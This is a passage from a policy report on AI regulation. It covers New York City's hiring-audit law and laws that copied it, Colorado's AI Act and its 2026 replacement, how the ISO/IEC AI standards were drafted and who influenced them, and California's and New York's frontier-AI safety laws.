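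Even a complete audit of a tool's output can miss discrimination elsewhere in the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. A New York-style audit would have found nothing wrong, but a stage-by-stage analysis showed that the ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.76 for full-time jobs and that pay gaps persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

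### Who checks the checkers

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department waits for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells hiring audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in the Gerchick collection.

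The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. These companies had at least tried to comply, and the department had not regularly looked for employers that had published nothing.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which was true, but it had hardly looked for any. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The Comptroller held that the law already allows proactive enforcement, whereas *Null Compliance* says the law doesn't give the department the investigative powers to do this. If the paper is right, jurisdictions that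 copy the law would need to add those powers.

### The copies of the audit

Other legislators began copying the law before the city enforced it. A New York State bill, A567, appeared in January 2023, three months before the final rules and six months before enforcement began. Proskauer's *New Jersey and New York Introduce Bills to Regulate Sale and Use* (2023) described the bill as modelled on the city law, and already warned that the city's rules might substantially limit which tools the law covered.

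| Bill | Evidence of borrowing | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| New York State A567 (2023) | Lawyers' comparison of the texts | Calls the audit a "disparate impact analysis" |
| New Jersey S2964 (2024) | Stated in the bill's own summary | Tests a tool's predicted compliance with the state's discrimination law |
| New Jersey S1588 | Likeness | Puts the duty on vendors |
| Pennsylvania HB1729 | Likeness | Different rules on candidates' consent |
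| New York State S7623 and A9315 | Written to fill gaps in the city law | Broader audits and more detailed notices |

DLA Piper (2023) noted the change of name in A567, and Holistic AI, a company that sells bias audits, compared the Pennsylvania bill and the New Jersey vendor bill with the city's law. The best evidence of a link to the city's law is for New Jersey's S2964, since BillTrack50's *NJ S2964* (2024) reproduces a summary describing the bill as "modeled after" New York City's regulations. S2964 defined a covered tool more broadly than the city's rule did, but it still had employers post audits on their own websites, a system *Null Compliance* had found unusable for job seekers. The bill never got out of committee and died in January 2026. No published account reports that any of the other bills became law.

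S1588 would fix one fault in the city's law by putting the duty on vendors. They usually hold the data and know how the model works, but a city has little authority over software companies based elsewhere. New York State bills would fix another fault, the law's narrow definition of covered tools. According to JD Supra's *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC’s AI Bias Audit*, the bills would cover tools even if a human manager plays the main part in the decision, and would let rejected applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Bills Push AI Worker Bias Guardrails Past NYC Law* (2024) reports that worker advocates preferred these bills to the city's law and to bills that vendors supported in other states.

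Researchers have proposed further fixes for future laws, though legislators who copied New York City's law in 2023 did not have this advice. *Null Compliance* recommends defining a covered tool by its purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give it, and setting a minimum impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, described lessons from their own auditing work to help other cities and states.

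### Colorado's law and its ancestors

Colorado's act came from more organised borrowing. In 2023, state legislators from both parties began meeting in the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group to compare ideas for AI bills. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, convened the meetings. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led the group and sponsored a bill, SB 2, that passed his state's Senate in 2024 but stalled in the House after the governor opposed it. Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator in the group, introduced a closely related bill that April, and Colorado enacted it. The two bills share their main definitions, their division of duties between developers and deployers, and much of their wording, so this counts as documented borrowing.

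The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, a term the EU AI Act also uses. These were systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person's job, education, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. If a company had complied with the act's specific duties, a court would presume (a "rebuttable presumption") that it had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

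Colorado's AI Act would have required a lender that uses software to score loan applicants to have a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and after any substantial change to the software. The assessment would have covered the software's purpose, data and performance, its known risks of discrimination and the measures against them, and the plan for monitoring it. The lender would have written these documents itself and not had to publish them, though the state attorney general could have asked for copies. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software. If it refused a loan, it would have had to give the main reasons, let the applicant correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Small deployers would have been exempt from much of the paperwork.

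The act gave voluntary standards legal weight in two places. It named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether a company's risk programme was reasonable. It also offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, provided that it otherwise complied with one of those documents or an equivalent. GLACIS (2026), which sells compliance services, calls this a "safe harbor", which somewhat overstates the protection because a certificate alone was not enough. Neither document sets a standard for results, so a lender could satisfy either one with software that treats women unfairly.

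### Virginia, Texas and the end of the original

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Other states copied it anyway. In New Mexico, where a similar bill followed in 2025, the legislature's handout *Colorado's SB24-205* presented the act to legislators as the country's first comprehensive AI law. The handout gave its start date as February 2026, so the act was not yet in force when they read it.

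Virginia's legislature passed a narrower version of Colorado's act in February 2025. It covered AI only if its output was the principal basis for a decision, a limit much like New York City's. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March, arguing that it would burden businesses and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. In Texas, the first draft of an AI bill included similar duties of care and impact assessments. The version that became law in June 2025 dropped them for private companies and prohibited discrimination only if it was intentional, but it kept a defence like Colorado's for companies that follow the NIST framework.

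Colorado postponed its AI Act from February to June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court, and a judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the attorney general had also said he wouldn't enforce it while new legislation was pending. The replacement, which Rodriguez also sponsored, was introduced on 1 May and signed on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

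| Question | The 2024 act | The 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Developers and deployers of "automated decision-making technology" |
| Trigger | The system is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | The technology "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Who checks | The deployer, in a yearly assessment; the attorney general on request | No assessment; a person reviews individual decisions on request |
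| What is published | A website statement about high-risk systems, and notice to the people affected | Notice before use, and an explanation after a bad outcome |
| What happens on failure | Action by the attorney general, with a defence for companies that fix the problem and follow a recognised framework | Action by the attorney general after 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem |

The replacement also drops the duty of care and the risk-management programmes. Companies must keep records for at least three years, and according to Holland & Knight (2026), they can no longer use a contract to make others pay for their own discriminatory use of the technology. That restriction may matter because vendors and their customers often agree privately on who pays for a lawsuit, and the customer is usually in the weaker position. BillTrack50 (2026) notes that the law creates no new right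 to sue.

Colorado cut what Gaikwad and colleagues call "procedural visibility", meaning what an institution records about its own systems. It kept most of what they call "public contestability", meaning what a person can learn, challenge and get corrected. In several of the earlier cases, including the US government's inventories of its own AI, the paperwork instead lasted longer than protections for the people affected.

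### Cost, vagueness and conflicting rules

Byte Back (2026) lists the objections to Colorado's act as its broad scope, the burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. A company could not know in advance how much testing would amount to "reasonable care". Employers and developers also complained about conflicting state laws, which the Trump administration has tried to override. The copies of New York City's audit support this complaint, because an employer hiring in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania could have needed different audits and consent procedures for the same software.

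The complaint about cost is hard to judge because nobody had to comply with Colorado's act. In New York, the predicted burden fell on few companies, since most found that the law didn't apply to them. But employers there can fairly complain that publishing an honest audit can expose them to lawsuits, while publishing nothing usually costs them nothing. A limited protection for employers that publish an audit and fix what it reveals would address this problem better than repeal.

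Polis had also objected that the 2024 act penalised discriminatory results regardless of intent. This argument is weaker because American employment law has covered unintended discrimination since the 1970s, and the 0.8 rule of thumb exists to detect it.

Civil rights and consumer groups replied that existing discrimination laws do little for people who don't know that software rejected them, and that the company holds all the evidence. Colorado's replacement law partly addresses these complaints by requiring notices and explanations. It is harder to address their point that discrimination by software often shows up only across many decisions. A woman refused a loan can have a person reconsider her application, and may get the loan, but her file alone won't show either of them that the lender's software refuses creditworthy women twice as often as men.

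New York City's audit can reveal a pattern of that sort, but the city doesn't require anyone to correct it. Under Colorado's new law, a person can get an individual decision corrected, but no one has to look for a pattern. The state's 2024 act required both correction and a search for patterns, though the company would have done the search itself.

Gaikwad and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof leaves people unprotected. New York City's law at least produced evidence, because it made some audits public and outsiders could count them. The states that copied it in 2023 could have waited a year for the first results. Waiting would not have helped the states that copied Colorado, because Colorado never applied its law. Its legislators repealed the impact assessments without having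 seen one, so nobody knows whether they would have caught anything.

The new law could still narrow before it takes effect. The attorney general must adopt rules on its disclosure requirements by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). If regulators or courts read "materially influence" the way New York City's department read "substantially assist", a lender could avoid the law by giving the software's score the same weight as a loan officer's opinion.

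## What went into the ISO/IEC standards on AI

Colorado's 2024 act named ISO/IEC 42001 as a benchmark for a company's risk programme, which gave legal weight to a text that an international committee had written. That committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), builds on earlier documents. Its standard on AI risk extends one that began in Australia and New Zealand in 1995, and ISO/IEC 42001, its management system standard, fills in a template that ISO uses for many other subjects. Its guidance on impact assessment closely resembles a form that Microsoft released about two months before the committee's project started, but no public record shows that anybody submitted the form to the committee.

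### A risk standard from Australia and New Zealand

In 1995 the standards bodies of Australia and New Zealand jointly published AS/NZS 4360, a risk management guide for any organisation. Under this guide, an organisation first establishes the context, meaning its goals and circumstances. It then identifies what could happen, analyses how likely and how serious each event would be, evaluates which risks need action, and treats those risks. It consults the people concerned and monitors the results throughout.

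ISO set up a working group in 2005 to write an international risk standard and used the 2004 edition of AS/NZS 4360 as the first draft. The preface to the Australian and New Zealand edition of the resulting standard, ISO 31000 (2009), documents this borrowing. ISO kept the steps and added a list of principles and a framework for making risk management part of an organisation's ordinary management. It also changed the definition of risk from the chance of something happening that would have an impact on objectives to the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Both definitions tie risk to objectives, which in practice usually means the objectives of whoever is doing the assessment. Australia and New Zealand then adopted ISO 31000 in place of their own standard.

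ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, takes over ISO 31000 entirely and adds points specific to AI, according to *SC 42* (Deussen, 2022), a slide presentation by the standard's editor. The standard lists typical causes of AI risk, such as the level of automation, poor explainability and faults in machine learning. Under the standard, an organisation's list of what it could damage includes things of value to individuals and society as well as its own assets.

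Even so, Deussen notes, the standard concerns risks to the organisation and treats effects on other people as part of those. The treatments he lists include sharing a risk, for instance by buying insurance, and increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity. If a bank's loan software wrongly refused creditworthy women, the bank could treat its own risk by insuring itself against discrimination claims, without giving the women loans.

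No duties were dropped between 1995 and 2023, because all three documents are guidance and none is meant for certification. The risk steps also reached the United States. In comments on a 2022 draft of the NIST framework, Amazon Web Services proposed a passage describing both that framework and ISO/IEC 23894 as derived from ISO 31000. NIST's final text takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, which is a weaker connection than Amazon's wording suggested.

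### From proposal to published standard

In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 49 participating members, which take part in the work and must vote, and 26 observers. More than 800 experts contributed. Britain's member is BSI, the government-appointed national standards body, which represents the country at ISO, the IEC and the European standards bodies, according to BSI (2023).

A standard normally goes through six stages. ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessment, took almost three years.

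1. Somebody with the right to do so, usually a national body, proposes a project. The participating members vote on it, and several must also promise to supply experts. The project for 42005 began on 9 August 2022, according to DIN's *Information technology*, the German standards body's page about it.
2. Experts in a working group write drafts, with an editor who keeps the text. 42005 was at this stage in November 2022.
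3. The committee's national bodies comment on a draft, and the working group revises it until there is consensus. By ISO's definition, consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. It doesn't mean that everybody agrees.
4. All the national members of ISO and the IEC can vote on an enquiry draft and send comments.
5. They vote yes or no on a final draft. The ballot on 42001 ran for eight weeks, from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of that draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023).
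6. ISO and the IEC publish the standard. 42005 came out in May 2025.

Some ideas take years to reach the first stage. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reported that its group on trustworthiness was keeping a preliminary item on human oversight open in 2024, although the item had already produced one approved project.

A draft passes each of the last two votes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, not counting abstentions. Because the second condition includes votes from other countries, those that took no part in the drafting can decide the outcome. For example, if participating members vote 24 for and 12 against and no other country votes, the draft has its two-thirds but fails because a third of the votes are negative. If 12 other countries also vote in favour, the 12 negative votes are exactly a quarter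 of 48, and the draft passes.

Countries vote on the standards, but individual experts draft them in working groups. Each country has one vote, and its standards body usually settles its position in a national committee. The experts speak for themselves, not for the country that appointed them. Many work for companies, which may be from other countries. A list of Indian experts from BIS, the Indian standards body, includes an employee of the American chipmaker Intel, one from Infosys and a BIS official. More than 85 liaison organisations, such as MLCommons, can contribute but have no vote.

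Outsiders can see little of how these standards are drafted. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that only ISO/IEC members, or people with access through a national member, could read the draft of at least one AI assurance standard. A civil society group may therefore have to join a national committee before it can read a draft and object to its wording.

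### What 42001 can certify, and what 42005 adds

ISO's own earlier standards are the best-documented source for ISO/IEC 42001. It takes its structure from ISO's common text for management system standards, which also underlies ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Deussen's slides, which show a draft from a year before publication, describe an effort to change that common text as little as possible so that the standards would stay compatible. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 will recognise the sequence: understand the organisation, get the leadership to commit, plan, provide resources, operate, evaluate and improve.

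The AI content is mostly in two places. The first is the duty to assess the risks and impact of AI systems. In ISO's drafting, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft said that the organisation "shall" assess the possible consequences for individuals and societies, document the results, and make them available to interested parties, but only "where appropriate". The second place is an annex of controls in nine groups, covering subjects such as data quality, event logs, suppliers and the reporting of concerns. An organisation can leave out a control if it gives a reason.

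The organisation itself, a customer or an independent certifier can check all this, but only the certifier can issue the certificate that companies advertise. In the bank example, the certifier would ask who assessed the loan software, when, and what management did about the findings. But the standard sets no maximum gap between refusal rates for men and women, so a bank could find a large gap, record its reasons for accepting it, and still have a sound management system. The bank also decides which of its activities the system covers, so a customer who sees the certificate should check that it includes the loan software.

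Certifiers had no AI-specific rules until July 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 set out requirements for bodies that audit against 42001. According to Deussen, these cover the auditors' competence and the time an audit needs. Auditors who certified companies in the first year and a half worked under general rules for management systems.

Deussen also explained that the committee started 42005 because ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment and 23894 recommends taking effects on people into account, but neither gives instructions for carrying out an assessment. ISO/IEC published those instructions in 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, the official title of 42005. About a third of the main text describes how to set up the process, and most of the rest covers what to write down. An annex contains an example template. The standard is guidance,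 so nobody can get a certificate for following it. ISO/IEC charges 181 Swiss francs for the 39-page document.

The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) gives organisations some demanding advice. They should consider a new assessment when the intended use, the data, the users or the law changes, and they should finish it before they make the change. But they also decide which systems need an assessment. An organisation may assess only "high-risk" systems if it documents its own definition of high risk. For most of the public-sector templates in this history, a government or regulator makes that decision.

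The same draft still shows its tracked changes. The heading "Actual and potential impacts" in the older contents list became "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts", which narrows what an organisation has to look for. The older list also included "examples" of templates, but the published standard has only one.

### The likeness to Microsoft's form

In June 2022, Microsoft (2022) released the impact assessment template that its own teams use. Teams first describe the system, then list each intended use and the people who might benefit or suffer from it, describe failures and misuse, and propose ways to reduce the harms. Many of the template's headings have close counterparts in 42005, and some match Deussen's outline of the working draft from November 2022 even better.

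| Microsoft's template, June 2022 | Working draft of 42005, November 2022 | Published 42005, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System description | System description | AI system description |
| System features | System features | AI system functionalities and capabilities |
| Geographic areas and languages | Geographical area, languages | Geographical area and languages |
| Deployment environment complexity | Deployment environment | Deployment environment complexity and constraints |
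| Stakeholders, potential benefits, and potential harms | Stakeholders; benefits and harms | Relevant interested parties; benefits and harms |
| Potential impact of failure, and of misuse, on stakeholders | System failures and misuse | AI system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Restricted uses; Sensitive Uses | Sensitive uses, prohibited uses | Sensitive uses, restricted uses |
| Technology readiness; task complexity; role of humans | No heading | No heading |

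Any impact assessment needs a description of the system, so the match in the first row is not evidence that one form drew on the other. "Geographic areas and languages" and "deployment environment complexity" are much less obvious headings. Microsoft's form is titled "Responsible AI Impact Assessment for [System Name]", and the example template in the final draft begins "AI system impact assessment for [system name or identification]".

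Canada's questionnaire matches ISO/IEC 42005 much less closely. Most of its six risk areas, such as algorithm, impact and data, have counterparts in the standard, as they would in almost any assessment. But the standard has no section on administrative decisions and uses none of Canada's distinctive wording. It also has no points system, so organisations set their own thresholds, whereas Canada's scoring assigns a level.

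Microsoft's template may also have reached the standard through Deussen, who was Microsoft's national standards officer for Germany and, in November 2022, the editor of 42005. In September 2022 Microsoft (2022) also sent the template to NIST with comments on the draft NIST framework, hoping to inform "the ongoing discussion", and in the same letter pointed NIST to the new 42005 project.

The close likeness and the editor from Microsoft are a strong hint of borrowing, but the published foreword names only the committee, and no official statement, meeting report or contribution that mentions the template has come to light. This lack of a public record is weak evidence either way, because contributions to a working group normally stay among its members. Some of the shared headings could also have come from earlier company practice or academic work on documenting AI models. The standard could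 not have influenced Microsoft's form, because the project began after Microsoft had released the form.

For a shorter match in 42001, it is less clear which text came first. Microsoft's form has teams report a "sensitive use" if a system could affect someone's "legal position or life opportunities", cause "physical or psychological injury" or threaten human rights. In the 42001 draft, organisations should consider effects on "the legal position or life opportunities of individuals", their "physical or psychological well-being" and human rights, in the same order, and then on society. But that draft was already at the enquiry stage in November 2022, so the committee may have written the list before Microsoft published its form, and either text could have drawn on the other.

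If the committee did start from Microsoft's template, it took the questions and left out the company's rules for using them.

| Question | Microsoft's own teams | ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every team that builds an AI system | Nobody | Organisations that want a certificate, or that a contract or law obliges |
| Trigger | Early in development, then yearly, for new uses and before each release stage | The organisation decides | AI systems within the scope that the organisation sets |
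| Who checks | Named reviewers inside the company | The organisation's own approval process | Internal auditors, and an outside certifier for the certificate |
| What is published | No publication step | Process documents go to interested parties, where appropriate | Assessment results go to interested parties, where appropriate |
| What happens on failure | The team lacks the approvals it needs to begin development | No provision | Corrective action, or no certificate |

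The rules in the Microsoft column come from the template and from the company's Responsible AI Standard, which requires staff to complete an assessment for every Microsoft AI system. A standards committee can't impose such a requirement on anyone. But an organisation that uses 42005 to meet the impact assessment requirement in 42001 is under some pressure to do the assessment, because a certifier will want to see it.

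### The European committee

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have a separate AI committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards that support the EU AI Act. Most of the published numbers about who writes AI standards cover this committee, not SC 42. They come from *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying in the EU.

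The committee doesn't publish its membership, so the researchers searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who described themselves, or were described by others, as members. Of the 143 they found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

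The European Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200, so the list covers at most about 70% of them. The list may overrepresent industry, because consultants and company staff have more to gain from advertising their committee work on LinkedIn than trade union officials do, though the researchers see no reason to think it is skewed. The true share of industry could be somewhat lower than 55%, but it is unlikely to be a small minority, since the Commission acknowledges that industry supplies most participants.

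Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies send in their internal policies, and those who already have one "can set the frame". The closer the standard is to a company's own policy, the less the company has to change. His account fits the similarity between ISO/IEC 42005 and Microsoft's form very well, but he was describing standard-setting in general, and the investigation doesn't mention the form.

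Large companies also have more ways to be heard because they can join the national committee of every country where they have an office, while a small German firm can join only the German one. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. This is one person's account, but public membership lists also suggest an imbalance. Two of the 89 members of Britain's national committee on AI came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one came from industry.

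### The international committee

The evidence about SC 42 is thinner. The investigation's only general figures on ISO come from a 2004 study, done long before SC 42 existed. Its sources who had worked in both committees described the international one as almost entirely made up of big technology companies. The investigation also looked at seven international standards for which the European committee had listed editors. Six of the editors represented companies, including two who represented Microsoft.

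The affiliations of people who lead work on the standards can be hard to establish. SC 42 lists its chair under the United States, while Corporate Europe Observatory describes the chair as a vice-president in the research arm of Huawei, a Chinese company. Corporate Europe Observatory also calls the editor of 42001 "Microsoft's Marta Janczarski". But RegHorizon's *Marta Janczarski*, an undated profile, says she became editor as a Canadian expert, after advising Canadian innovators on behalf of the Standards Council of Canada. By November 2022 she was listed under Ireland. An employer's name beside a standard therefore doesn't show whose ideas went into its first draft, and Janczarski's Canadian background doesn't show that Canada's questionnaire did. In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved her as head of the working group responsible for both 42001 and 42005.

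The best study of the international bodies is *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), by Roberts and Ziosi at the University of Oxford. They interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work on rival documents, mainly about fairness in large language models. Some interviewees were positive about SC 42, and one called AI the most diverse standards process they had taken part in. Others said that civil society, small firms and participants from poorer countries were often missing. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Another said that big technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five.

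Company influence is also uneven. Several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards bodies. They have no tradition of working there, and their products work without a shared standard, whereas the internet needs shared standards to function. Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees for variety, so their study is good evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often it does.

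The committees have three main defences. The first is expertise, and the Commission calls the industry majority a "functional feature" of highly technical documents. This defence has some merit for impact assessments, because a company that has made its engineers fill in a form knows which questions they can answer. Microsoft's headings on failure and misuse, for example, are a useful part of 42005. Expertise is a weaker reason for letting companies decide how much harm is acceptable, because engineers have no special knowledge of that.

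Consensus is meant to stop one group from forcing through a text that others strongly oppose, but it also tends to favour weak wording. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money and that lobbying often kept ISO/IEC texts at the level of recommendations. Differences between national laws also encourage weak wording. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that a standard built on the American 0.8 rule of thumb for selection rates would be illegal to use in the UK. A committee of 49 countries can agree that an organisation should test for bias much more easily than it can agree on which result counts as a pass.

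The last safeguard is that each country gets one vote, so Ireland has as much say in a ballot as the United States. SC 42 says that developing countries make up a third of its members. But Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from poorer countries often abstain because they have been less involved in the work. Since abstentions don't count, each one gives a little more weight to the countries that do vote. By the time a final draft reaches the ballot, the working group has already written the text, and a country can only accept or reject it as a whole.

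Wider participation can also slow the work, and ISO standards already take 18 to 36 months. Interviewees said that members who joined late had reopened questions the group had almost agreed on. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and the IEC should concentrate on general processes that change slowly, and leave detailed test methods to faster organisations such as MLCommons and the government AI safety institutes.

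### The finished standards come home

Once ISO and the IEC publish a standard, national bodies can issue it under their own numbers. Standards Australia (2024) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2024, two months after publication, and expected it to become the key standard for AI governance in the country. The British edition of ISO/IEC 42005 reproduces the ISO/IEC text after a short national foreword. Adoption of this kind leaves the text unchanged and adds no duties.

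Governments have trade reasons to use the same texts in law. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions. The committee's members know this may happen, since the cover of the final draft of 42001 carries a notice that drafts may become "standards to which reference may be made in national regulations". Australia's national framework cites 42001, as Colorado's act did.

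The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. American technology companies pushed for 42001 to serve as the standard for it, according to an expert who served on both committees. The European committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, objected that 42001 concerns organisations, whereas the Act concerns products. The dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year. The committee eventually went through the text of 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest.

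The definition of risk also caused trouble. ISO's AI standards use essentially the ISO 31000 definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't align with the Act, because ISO's definition covers risk to the organisation and the Act's covers risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO's definition, the expert said, a company could have weighed people's rights against "opportunity and profit". Nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until the European committee considered it as the basis for a law.

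European bodies have since adopted 42001 anyway. The Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) is designated SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, where EN marks a European standard. Adoption doesn't make a certified company compliant with the Act. A European standard gives a provider the legal presumption of compliance only if the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

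## State laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois

Several developers of the most capable AI models took little part in the ISO/IEC standards but wrote their own safety policies, and three US states have since turned that practice into law. These laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that only a handful of models exceed that figure today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

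The largest of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California enacted this duty in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The duty to publish changed little from the early versions of the laws. Those versions also centered on a rule that a company must not release a model it cannot make safe, but none of the three laws now contains that rule.

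### Company policies, the Seoul commitments and the EU code

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set safeguards for each level. If a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards, the company would pause. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would not release a model that it still rated high risk after safeguards. Each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and judged the results.

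In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Nobody could enforce these promises, and several signatories missed the deadline.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, had more legal backing. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code describes one way to do that. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did, but the Act's duties still apply to them. Signatories write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They must also normally use independent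 outside evaluators. The code's publication requirement is weaker, because a company has to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, acknowledges that it builds on the companies' own practices. It finds that the major developers had already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently enough. This is much better evidence of corporate influence than the resemblance between Microsoft's assessment form and ISO/IEC 42005, which no official text acknowledges.

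### What California gave up

California had tried a stricter law first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) (SB 1047) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol before training began. Courts would have judged whether a developer took reasonable care partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so the best company policies could have raised the legal standard for other developers.

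Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for a report, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, drew on it for SB 53.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
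|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of "critical harm" is unreasonable | No ban; the framework describes how the company decides |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026, with a redacted report published | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
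| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the computing threshold, the published safety document, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It did little to address the governor's stated objection, since it still applies only to very large models and now exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the main duties.

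Much of the weakening happened in the last weeks before the vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis dated 11 September, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, which matters because outside testers are often contractors. The changes also removed yearly independent audits. An earlier analysis by the same committee, *SB 53*, says the audits would have started only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

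SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious security breach, which a signatory must report within five days.

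SB 53 also has a gap in its penalties. Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but the act's fines apply only to large developers. A new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has almost no revenue would therefore face no fine under the act for failing to report.

### New York copied California twice

New York's first version borrowed from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. Its list of safety incidents closely followed SB 1047's, including the phrase "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape". It also had the same 72-hour reporting deadline, which started when the developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred.

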